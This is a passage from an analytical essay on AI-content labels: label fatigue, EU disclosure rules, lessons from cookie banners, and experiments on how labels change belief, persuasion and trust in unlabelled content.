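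Proving this may take laboratory tests and expert witnesses, while a sign costs a few dollars, and the law sets no penalty for a needless one. Hotels, restaurants and car parks therefore put up signs. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that Starbucks and other sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when coffee beans roast. The state exempted coffee the following year. Someone who sees the warning at both a petrol station and a café can't tell whether it marks a serious hazard or is only a legal precaution.

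California has since tried to make the warnings more specific, mainly by requiring businesses to name at least one of the chemicals. Claudia Polsky and Megan Schwarzman defend the law in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (2021), arguing that many companies changed their products to avoid needing a warning, which protects shoppers who never read one. That benefit depends on everyone wanting less of what the label discloses, as they do with lead in crockery. There is no similar agreement that people want less AI in their photographs.

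AI labelling has some of the same incentives. EU law sets large fines for leaving out a required label and none for adding an unnecessary one. But unlike a sign in a car park, an AI label can put people off. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two online experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer in which people engaged less with labelled posts. Influencers and advertisers therefore have a reason to leave labels off. Over-labelling is more likely where the label does no harm to the person who adds it, as with a line in a game's store description, or where software adds it automatically. In 2024 Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had only retouched, and after photographers complained, the company changed the wording to "AI info".

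### How often people see AI labels, and whether they look

Meta's figures for 1 to 29 October 2024 show how common AI labels already were. *Labeling AI Content* (Meta, 2025) counts a "view" each time the app displayed a label, whether or not anyone looked at it, and an "action" each time someone interacted with the label, such as by clicking to learn more.

| App | Label views | Actions | Views per action |
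|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | about 14,600 |
| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | about 16,700 |
| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | about 310 |

If Instagram had roughly two billion monthly users at the time, the average user's app displayed about 500 labels in those four weeks, or 17 a day, which is more than enough for people to get used to them.

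The last column doesn't measure fatigue, because one month's figures can't show a decline. Threads had far fewer labelled posts than the other two apps, and its users acted on labels about fifty times as often per view, but Threads also has a different layout and different users. A low rate also doesn't show that people missed the label, since someone who reads "AI info" and understands it has no need to click.

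The figures are also easy to misquote. According to Sørensen's article, Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, said that only about 0.006% of users engaged with Meta's labels. That figure matches Instagram's actions divided by its views. The share of users must be much higher, because each user accounts for hundreds of views.

Wessel attributes the low figure to Meta's labels being so discreet that people easily miss them, which would be a failure to notice rather than fatigue. YouTube's disclosures were also easy to miss, because it often put them in a video's expanded description. In May 2026, it announced that labels would appear directly below the player on ordinary videos and over the picture on short ones. If people begin to notice labels there and later stop, fatigue will be a better explanation.

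Eye tracking can show whether people look at all. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people 240 faces for four seconds each, with the label "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or with no label. People looked at labelled faces more often but more briefly each time, and their total viewing time stayed about the same. Brain recordings suggested that they also registered the presence of a label early on.

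So people respond to AI labels in a quiet laboratory with one face on the screen. Each participant saw about 160 labelled faces in a 45-minute session, which would be enough to look for habituation. But the researchers' statistical models don't include the order of the faces, so the results don't show whether the response faded. Someone could check this using the public data.

### The missing long-run studies

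Most experiments on AI labels last only minutes. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed twelve posts to each of 877 people in Germany. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) lists its "static, one-shot presentation" among its limitations and adds that repeated labels may affect people differently. These experiments measure how a label affects people who have just seen it for the first time and are paying attention because a researcher asked them to.

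Some labels have little effect even when they are new. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, a basic notice that a chatbot was AI did not significantly change how people saw it. Warnings that the chatbot tended to flatter its users did slightly reduce their trust in it. A platform whose users ignored the basic notice after a year would be wrong to blame fatigue, because the notice had no measurable effect from the start.

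There is very little evidence on the effects of labels over weeks or months. Szczesna, a designer of AI products, writes in *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does* that a 2026 longitudinal study found the effect of AI labels on sharing had dropped significantly after eighteen days. The article doesn't name the study or describe its methods, so it is little more than a reason to look for the study. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered a randomised experiment with four labelled groups and one control group on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. This would at least test labels where people normally see them.

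Measuring fatigue properly takes more than repeating a survey a year later. People are also becoming more familiar with AI, and this alone could change their reactions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a useful way to separate the causes:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Here τₜ is the effect of a tool at time *t* on people who have already used it repeatedly, δₜ is its effect at that time on people using it for the first time, and Δₜ is the difference earlier exposure makes. The paper is about tools that advise decision-makers, but the same sum applies to labels.

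Suppose a label reduces sharing by 10 percentage points when it first appears. Six months later, it reduces sharing by 3 points among people who have seen it daily and by 7 points among people who have never seen it before. Habituation then accounts for 4 of the 7 points lost. The other 3 were lost even among newcomers, perhaps because the public now cares less about AI. A platform could measure this by randomly assigning users to see labels throughout a trial, only at the end, or never, and comparing the first two groups with the third.

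### What other warnings can tell us about AI labels

AI labels meet most of the conditions that speed up habituation. They are frequent, small and similar to other tags, and people who ignore them usually face no consequences. Attention to them will therefore very likely fall.

The older studies of browser warnings and drug alerts don't show how fast or how far attention to AI labels will fall. Those warnings interrupt people and require a response, whereas an AI label only appears beside something more interesting. People probably notice it less from the start, so there is less attention to lose. Missing an AI label also usually matters less than ignoring a drug alert, which can kill a patient, because most AI labels are on things like pictures of sunsets and cartoons.

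Habituation also matters less when people go looking for information. Someone with a nut allergy keeps reading ingredient lists, and a player who refuses to buy games with AI art will probably keep checking Steam's notice. Fatigue mainly threatens labels meant to alert people who weren't thinking about AI, such as voters who hear a cloned voice.

For those voters, missing labels are currently a more certain problem than label fatigue. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that the platforms had labeled only 33% of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes in areas such as elections and public health. Labeling more posts like these would be worth some extra fatigue.

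### How regulators and industry have responded

In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission wants notices to suit their context and audience, partly to avoid "banner blindness". It rejects blanket statements such as "Services on this website use AI" because they don't tell people which services or responses come from AI. It also rejects statements that only describe the technology, such as "this system uses LLMs".

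One prominent notice before a person's first conversation with a system will usually be enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders for riskier uses, including financial or health advice, AI companions, and systems that deal with children or people in distress. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

This fits the evidence fairly well, since it limits repetition to cases where forgetting could do harm. But a lonely person who talks to an AI companion every evening will see the most reminders and will probably get used to them soonest. Research on varied warnings suggests changing the form of the reminder, but the European Commission recommends standardised visual indicators because people recognise them more easily. A provider could do both by keeping the symbol and changing the reminder's wording or timing.

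These paragraphs cover only systems that talk to people. Nothing similar limits the number of labels on content. Each deep fake needs its own label, so a person who watches fifty in an evening will see fifty labels.

Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, predicts that people will tune out AI disclosure labels, as many have done with cookie banners. Irfan wants regulators to require independent tests of whether people understand a label, whether it gives them false confidence in unlabelled content, and whether it works for people with disabilities. These are good tests, but a label could pass all three with people seeing it for the first time. To detect the fatigue Irfan predicts, testers would have to check whether people still notice the label after months of use.

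Industry groups also warn about fatigue, though they usually stand to gain from fewer labels. Caroline Giegerich of the IAB, a trade body for online advertising, told Beet.TV that "if you over label everything, consumers will just tune out". She also said that labelling all AI use could hurt advertisers by drawing attention to it.

Research on habituation supports the industry's warning, but the industry's interest is a reason to check which labels it would remove. The IAB's guidelines call for labels only where AI could deceive consumers. Giegerich's example is a synthetic person who recommends a wrinkle cream to buyers expecting a real customer's experience. A rule that reliably put a clear label on that advertisement, but not on one with a retouched background, would reduce fatigue without hiding much that buyers need to know. The technology platforms from the IAB's working group could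 help settle how serious the fatigue is by publishing how often people open a label in its first month and in its twelfth.

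## Cookie banners as a precedent

Cookie banners are the best-known disclosure that people learned to click away, and Irfan expects AI labels to resemble them. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep people logged in or remember their shopping basket. Others let advertising companies recognise the same browser on thousands of sites and build a profile of its user. European legislators wanted people to know about this tracking and to be able to refuse it.

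### From informed consent to a pop-up

In 2009 the EU tightened its 2002 ePrivacy Directive, partly because copyright owners had been secretly installing anti-piracy software on people's computers. Since then, websites have had to give people "clear and comprehensive information" and get their consent before storing anything on their devices, unless the storage is strictly necessary for the service. Many sites responded by showing a banner that said they used cookies, and treated anyone who kept reading as having agreed.

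The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set a higher standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must give it by a clear action, so a box that the site has already ticked does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report in *(Un)informed Consent* that the share of popular European websites with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect.

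The researchers examined 1,000 of these notices from August 2018 and found that 86% offered either no choice or only a confirmation button that changed nothing. While 92% linked to a privacy policy, only 39% named a specific purpose for the cookies.

Many website owners installed a ready-made pop-up from a specialist supplier. The supplier's software shows the pop-up, records the visitor's answer and passes it to advertising companies. IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising, wrote a common standard for these pop-ups. Under this standard, a website owner could use a single pop-up to ask about as many as 400 companies.

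### How design changed people's answers

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notice on a German shopping site and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. They first tested the same accept-or-decline notice in different positions on the screen. When it appeared in the bottom left corner, 37% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 3% when it was a bar across the top. The corner notice probably got more interaction because it covered the text people had come to read.

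They then changed the number of options and whether the site had ticked the boxes in advance. Cookiebot, a supplier of pop-ups, provided data from 2,000 other sites for comparison. The table covers people who either accepted or refused all optional cookies.

| Boxes for optional cookies | Accepted all, German shopping site | Accepted all, Cookiebot's sites |
|---|---|---|
| Unticked at the start | 0.16% of 1,239 people | 5.59% of about 1.1 million |
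| Ticked at the start | 83.55% of 1,380 people | 98.84% of about 2 million |

The German site showed the versions in turn, so the two groups of visitors should have had similar views on privacy. Most people evidently pressed the button without changing the boxes, typically after seven or eight seconds, so the site's default became their answer. The wording mattered much less. Saying that the site "collects your data" rather than "uses cookies" made little difference, and a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

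The researchers also surveyed visitors about why they had clicked. Of the 61 who answered, 44 said the notice annoyed them and only 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Such a small group of volunteers can't represent all visitors, but their answers are consistent with how quickly people clicked.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested the effect of moving the "reject all" button off the first page of a consent pop-up. They gave 40 people a browser extension that added pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. The participants lived in the United States, where real European pop-ups were less likely to interfere. Moving the button raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on the second page.

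Most of the participants were students or graduates, and the researchers had found many of them through a computer science mailing list, so they probably knew more about tracking than the average person. Even so, only 17 of their 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies to allow, and 93% of their interactions never went past the banner's first page.

### How few banners met the law

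In September 2019 the same researchers scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and analysed 680 pop-ups from five leading suppliers. They checked three minimum requirements: people had to consent by a clear action, rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and one in six treated visiting the site as consent. Sites that listed their advertising partners and other outside companies had a median of 315, and reading the companies' descriptions would have taken about 32 minutes per site.

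The true share of lawful pop-ups was probably even lower, because the scan couldn't check whether the information in them was accurate or whether the site respected the visitor's answer. Nouwens and colleagues summarise a study by Matte, Bielova and Santos, which found that 12% of 1,426 sites reported the visitor's consent to advertisers before the visitor had chosen anything.

*Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) inspected the consent notices of 300 news outlets by hand. According to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), it found "dark patterns" in 297 of them. These are designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

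A site may also ignore its own "reject" button. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, wrote software that operated the notices on 97,000 websites. About 65% of the sites that let visitors refuse probably kept collecting data from those who did.

Regulators did sometimes act. *Cookiescanner* (2023), a paper about a tool for checking consent notices, mentions a €150 million fine for Google, which had put the option to refuse behind an extra click. Within months of the fine, Google began adding a "reject all" button in Europe.

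### The attempt to move the choice into the browser

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting the number of cookie banners as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One of its aims was to "limit consent fatigue", a phrase White quotes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Under the draft Article 88b, people could set their preference once in a browser or device, which would send it to each website as a machine-readable signal that the website would have to obey. Media outlets would be exempt, and people could still make exceptions for individual sites. California and many other US states already require websites to respect such signals, according to a September 2026 *Open Letter* from noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

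None of this is law yet, and the signal may be dropped. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that leaves it out. The Council would instead exempt six uses of cookies from consent, including counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page's content (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Sites would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*) and could still insist on the signal when the two institutions negotiate. Until they agree on a text, the existing rules apply.

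Privacy groups want the signal back. In the open letter, 19 organisations, businesses and academics call banners a tool for "malicious compliance" and point out that EU law doesn't require them, because a site that doesn't track people has no need to ask. Noyb writes that only about 3 to 10% of people want tracking, depending on the study, yet misleading designs get up to 90% to consent. The group blames the Council's decision on lobbying by Google, which had argued that the signal would badly damage online advertising. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) also reports intensive lobbying before the Council dropped the article. Noyb is campaigning for one side, but the experiments would lead us to expect the gap it describes between what people want and what they click.

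### What AI labels share with cookie banners

Some participants in the American experiment complained that cookie pop-ups came too often, which is hard to avoid when each website has its own. AI labels may appear even more often, because a website can store a visitor's answer for months, while a label appears again with every post.

Cookie banners and AI labels also look similar across very different levels of risk. A site that only counts its visitors may show much the same banner as one that shares their data with 500 companies. Similarly, the label "AI info" could appear on both a retouched holiday photo and a fake video of a political candidate.

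Companies can also comply in appearance only. A website whose confirmation button changed nothing could still point to its notice, much as a game developer can point to a statement that it "may use" AI tools. Ready-made software spreads such practices quickly, but it can spread good ones too. Of the 80 British sites that met the minimum requirements, 73 used the same supplier, Quantcast, whose pop-ups never treated browsing as consent. Platforms and makers of AI tools have similar power over labels, since one company's default wording can appear on millions of pictures.

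### Where the comparison breaks down

Cookie banners interrupt people and make them choose, but AI labels don't, so people have less reason to resent a label and can overlook it more easily. In the American experiment, participants ignored pop-ups more than three times as often when they could still use the page as when the pop-up blocked it. An AI label is more like the bar at the top of the German shopping site, which 97% of visitors didn't interact with, although people can read a label without clicking on it.

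Overlooking an AI label also has different consequences from clicking "accept" on a cookie banner without reading it. The click gives hundreds of companies permission to use a person's data, perhaps for months, whereas overlooking a label gives no permission and leaves the person worse off only if the content then misleads them.

Websites earned money from tracking, so they had a reason to design cookie banners that got people to agree. Publishers don't need a viewer's agreement to show an AI-made picture, but those who expect a label to reduce engagement will want it to be small, vague or missing. The safeguards in cookie law, such as unticked boxes and accept and reject buttons that are equally easy to use, wouldn't prevent a pale grey caption, so rules for AI labels have to cover size, position and wording.

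Cookie banners offer users nearly the same choice on every site, so a browser could store that choice and apply it everywhere. An AI label, however, gives a fact about a particular picture or text, which no browser setting can supply in advance.

### Whether enforcement was the real problem

Nouwens and colleagues draw a different lesson from the failure of banners. Hardly any website offered the choice that the law required, so we can't tell from the record whether people would have used it well. The researchers think that regulators should scan for violations automatically, as they did, and write that enforcement "is sorely lacking". Google added its new button after being fined, which suggests that penalties can work. If the researchers are right, the EU's AI labelling rules need inspectors and fines more urgently than exemptions.

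The evidence on refusal supports this reading. On the German site, most people who answered a notice with unticked boxes refused all optional cookies, and participants in the American experiment refused more often when the refuse button was immediately visible. But when the German site showed plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than declined. Strict enforcement would probably have lowered consent rates, but how much would have depended on the designs regulators allowed.

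It would have done less to inform anyone. On the German site, people made the same quick click whether the boxes were ticked or unticked by default, so changing the default turned accepting everything into refusing. A lawful pop-up can still show a list of hundreds of companies to someone who came to read something else. Noyb blames the tracking industry rather than disclosure, but it is asking for a signal instead of better banners.

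AI labels would also be harder to enforce than cookie rules. Software can count the clicks needed to reach a "reject" button and record which cookies a site sets, yet regulators left most violations alone. They have no equally reliable way to tell whether a chatbot wrote an unlabelled article. A labelling rule that depends on catching people who leave the label off will therefore probably do worse than the cookie rules did.

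### Lessons for AI labels

The Council's exemptions are based on the sensible idea that websites should not ask about uses hardly anyone would refuse. For AI, the obvious exemptions are the job applicant's spelling correction and the automatic sharpening of a holiday photo. Fewer trivial labels would make the remaining ones more worth reading. But legislators need to write such a list carefully, because every company will consider its own use harmless. The Council's six exemptions already include measuring some advertisements, which visitors may not think the website needs.

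A label also has to give the important information at first sight. If people rarely went past the first page of a consent pop-up, few will open a menu to find out whether "AI info" means that AI brightened the sky or invented a person. Google's press-and-hold feature in Messages will help people who are already suspicious, but it won't alert anyone else.

People could still choose once, through a software setting, how they want to be told about AI use. They might set a browser or app to hide AI-made pictures, label only the realistic ones, or show no labels. The software would need a machine-readable mark on each file, and someone would have to make companies comply. Earlier privacy signals failed partly because nobody forced companies to honor them. Microsoft's browser supported P3P, a machine-readable language for describing websites' privacy practices, but few websites adopted it. Browsers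 later offered a "Do Not Track" setting, which most websites ignored.

EU law has only half of such a system for AI, because it requires providers to mark their output but doesn't require platforms to preserve the marks. California will go further by requiring large platforms to let users inspect the marks, though users will still have to look for themselves.

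## What readers conclude from a label, and from its absence

Even people who read a label may not draw the intended conclusion. Someone who sees "AI-generated" under a post may conclude that a machine made the picture, that the event in it never happened, or that the post is a poor reason to change their mind. They may also judge the next, unlabeled post differently. Researchers measure these effects separately because one can occur without the others. In one large experiment, nearly everyone believed the label, but it did not measurably change their opinions.

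### Who people think made it

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed each of 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

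Most readers believe a label that says who wrote a message, even when the label is false. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed it, although it was false. Without a label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

Without a label, people's guesses about who made a work may depend on whether they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of art, found that people tend to credit the works they like to humans, whether or not a human made them. The data don't show whether liking a work leads people to think a person made it, or the reverse.

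People also have to work out what "AI-generated" means. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw labelled headlines with no explanation. Others first read one of three definitions: AI had polished a journalist's text, AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, or AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. People who got no explanation rated the headlines much like people who were told that AI had done everything. For people who read either of the first two definitions, the label had no significant effect on ratings.

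If a news site's editor checks and corrects an AI summary, the label "AI-generated" would be accurate, but many readers would wrongly conclude that nobody had checked the text. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) warn of this problem in *Understanding AI transparency*, a summary of research for an EU working group on labels. They suggest also telling readers how the publisher used AI and what editorial standards apply.

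### Whether people believe it

AI labels usually lower belief a little. In an experiment with 1,976 Americans, Altay and Gilardi showed each person 16 headlines, half of them true. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how willing they would be to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label had a similar effect on headlines that people had written. Its effect was also similar for true and false headlines, so it didn't help participants tell them apart.

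Most of these experiments use paid online volunteers. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, who read an article about universal basic income on what looked like a BBC page. For some of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation.

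Half of the British participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. Their loss of perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller, which implies a loss of about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 for the other half. The label may therefore matter less as people get used to AI.

An older experiment on Airbnb profiles, which Mitrevska and colleagues describe, suggests something similar. Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles written by humans and attributed some of them to AI. The AI attribution reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If people came to assume that AI had helped with every profile, the label might stop lowering their trust.

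Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, which conflicts with the other results. Their label credited an "expert" AI model, and this may have reassured readers. The experiment didn't include a plain AI label, so it can't show whether the word "expert" explains the result.

*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU said whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-made images and half had images made by people. Half of the claims made with each kind of image were true. One group saw no labels. The others saw AI labels and knew that the platform had a system for adding them.

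The labels helped when an AI image accompanied a false claim, which is the kind of post legislators worry about most. The share of correct answers for these posts rose from 82.1% to 84.9%. But when an AI image illustrated a true claim, people who saw labels were more likely to wrongly reject it. Across all the posts, the labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The group with labels accepted 41% of the true claims, compared with 43% in the group without labels, and both groups accepted 28% of the false ones.

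That overall result depends on the mix of true and false posts. The researchers couldn't find enough real posts that paired an AI image with a true claim, so they wrote true captions for images that had originally accompanied false claims. In a feed where most realistic AI images illustrate false claims, labels would do more good than they did here. They would do less good if newspapers began routinely using AI images instead of stock photographs.

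### Labels about process and labels about harm

A label about how a picture was made doesn't directly tell readers whether its caption is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how content was made, from harm labels, such as "False", which warn that it may mislead. Hybrid labels do both.

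In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one post with a misleading AI image, then did unrelated tasks before rating how much they believed the post's claim. The table compares the results with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who asked 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 whether the events in a series of pictures had really happened. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

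| Label | Change in belief, Wittenberg and colleagues | Change in belief, Pawelczyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Manipulated | −0.27 | not tested |
| False | −0.23 | not tested |
| AI-generated and possibly misleading | −0.34 | −0.28 |

Harm labels appear to work better in the American figures, but the only statistically significant difference in the first experiment was between "Manipulated" and "AI-generated". The figure for the hybrid label comes from the second experiment, so it isn't directly comparable with the other three. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between their two labels, and suggest that people treat any label as a general reason for caution without thinking much about its wording.

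But their experiment didn't test that idea cleanly, because the text under the harm label's "Misleading" heading also disclosed that AI had generated the content. They therefore compared an AI label with an AI label plus a mild warning. Blunter wording may still work better, as the "False" label did for Altay and Gilardi.

The label "AI-generated" lowered belief about twice as much in the German experiment in 2025 as in the American one in 2023. That is a reason to doubt that labels are losing their effect as AI becomes familiar, but the two experiments used different pictures and populations, so they can't establish a trend.

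Wittenberg and colleagues also asked people whether they would share, like or comment on the post. The "AI-generated" label did not significantly change any of these intentions in either experiment. In the first, the "Manipulated" and "False" labels both made people less willing to share or like the post. A platform that knows a post is false and wants to slow its spread should therefore tell people it is false. The evidence on behaviour is mixed, though, because AI labels did reduce engagement in the experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer.

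A platform can apply process labels automatically when a file contains a record of AI use, while a label such as "False" usually requires a person to check the claim. Process labels are therefore easier to apply widely, and platforms may hope that readers will work out for themselves whether the content is true. But readers can easily infer too much from these labels. In the American experiments, people said on average that every label had helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, including labels that only described how it was made.

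More detailed labels don't necessarily correct this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 students AI images with labels of three lengths. The longest named the AI model and warned that the image might not represent real events. Students found it clearer and more informative than the plain label, but found the images no less believable. The sample was small, and AI had generated every labelled image in full, so the study couldn't test whether more detail corrects a mistaken assumption of full automation.

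### Whether it persuades them

The policy messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support was 0.11 points higher after reading a message with the AI label than after one with no label, which is effectively no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect.

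Compared with the false human label, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points, which was not statistically significant. Among people who believed the labels, the difference was 1.82 points, just short of significance. The comparison with no label matters more for policy, because most disclosure rules would leave human writing unlabelled.

This result is consistent with careful reading, because good reasons for paying student athletes are equally good whoever wrote them. The researchers had asked for evidence-based messages and corrected the errors in them. A label might have mattered more if the message had relied on a personal story, since an AI has no personal experiences to report.

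In some experiments, AI labels reduced persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset the effect. In another study by Ballot and colleagues, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further when they thought they were talking to a person.

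A much larger body of evidence points to little difference overall. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour equally well, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. The meta-analysis compared AI and human communicators in general, so it is only indirect evidence about labels.

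A video of a politician admitting to a crime is persuasive because it seems to show something that happened, so anyone who learns that it is fake should disregard it completely. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people do this in three experiments with a total of 673 participants.

In two of the experiments, people watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe and then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. In the second experiment, the average ratings were:

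| What people watched | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake confession, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake confession, after a warning that this video was a deepfake | 0.62 |
| Video with the confession drowned out | −0.29 |

The warning removed about three fifths of the video's influence. Even people who believed the warning tended to use the video when judging the man's guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated it as part of the story the researchers gave them. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found the same pattern in two later experiments with a fake accusation. Warnings made people more likely to think the video was fake but only partly reduced its effect on their judgement.

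A clear label on the candidate's cloned voice, if Slovak voters had seen it, would probably have reduced the damage but not undone it. Removing the recording or slowing its spread would have protected some people by keeping them from hearing it.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third group saw that warning with an added statement that such flattery harms relationships and well-being.

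The plain notice had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew that they were talking to AI. The two specific warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People were about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on how right people felt, because the confidence intervals include a drop of up to 0.2 standard deviations.

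The warnings also did not make people feel less understood by the chatbot. The researchers suggest that flattery may work through such feelings, while a warning changes only the user's considered opinion of the software. If so, a company would protect users better by making its chatbot less flattering than by rewording the warning.

### What people conclude when there is no label

Implied authenticity is the inference that content without an AI label was made without AI, or that it is true. The first inference is reasonable if labels cover most AI content. The second doesn't follow even if labels cover all of it, because people can mislead each other with real photographs.

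The idea comes from research on fact-checking. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines had warnings, people believed the headlines without warnings slightly more. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, this "implied truth effect" was about a third as large as the effect of the warnings themselves.

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels, in a test they had committed to in advance. Of the twelve posts each person saw, six had AI images. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images were labelled. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels lowered belief in labelled images by about 0.09 and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and a statistically insignificant 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. Most of the increase may therefore have come from people trusting real photographs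 a little more, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. In the second, the estimated increase was 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interval is about −0.01 to 0.02, which includes the German estimate, so this result is compatible with the German one. The effect may also differ between headlines and pictures. Together, the two studies suggest that implied authenticity is small, and they leave some doubt about whether it occurs with text at all.

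The second inference, that an unlabeled post is true, could do more harm. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw AI labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with images made by people. Someone might, for instance, post a real photograph of a flood with the wrong year and country. People may have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true, or they may have been looking so hard for AI that they overlooked older kinds of deception. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which matters because explaining more clearly what the label means would address the first problem but might make the second worse.

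The researchers also gave one group faulty labels. A third of the AI images had no label, and a third of the images made by people wrongly had one. This group was less likely to reject false claims with AI images than the group with accurate labels. The researchers conclude that people trusted the images with missing labels, but the result could also mean only that people had no label to warn them about those images. The mistaken labels on human-made images had no significant effect, whereas headlines lost credibility when Altay and Gilardi mislabelled them.

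Disclosure can also make people more suspicious of content in general. In one version of their experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky gave people only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The warning lowered the guilt rating for a real video of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49, so people relied less on genuine evidence. Labels on particular items seem to have less of this effect. Neither the British experiment nor those of Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels affected people's wider trust in news or concern about it.

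### Whether readers adjust by the right amount

Readers would also be wrong to ignore a missing label, because it is evidence that an image is not synthetic. If 100 of 1,000 images are synthetic and a platform labels some of those 100 and no others, fewer than 10% of the unlabelled images are synthetic.

| Synthetic images with a label | Images without a label | Synthetic share of the unlabelled images |
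|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30 | 970 | 7.2% |
| 90 | 910 | 1.1% |

In general, if a share *p* of all images is synthetic and the platform labels a share *c* of those, the synthetic share of the unlabelled images is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

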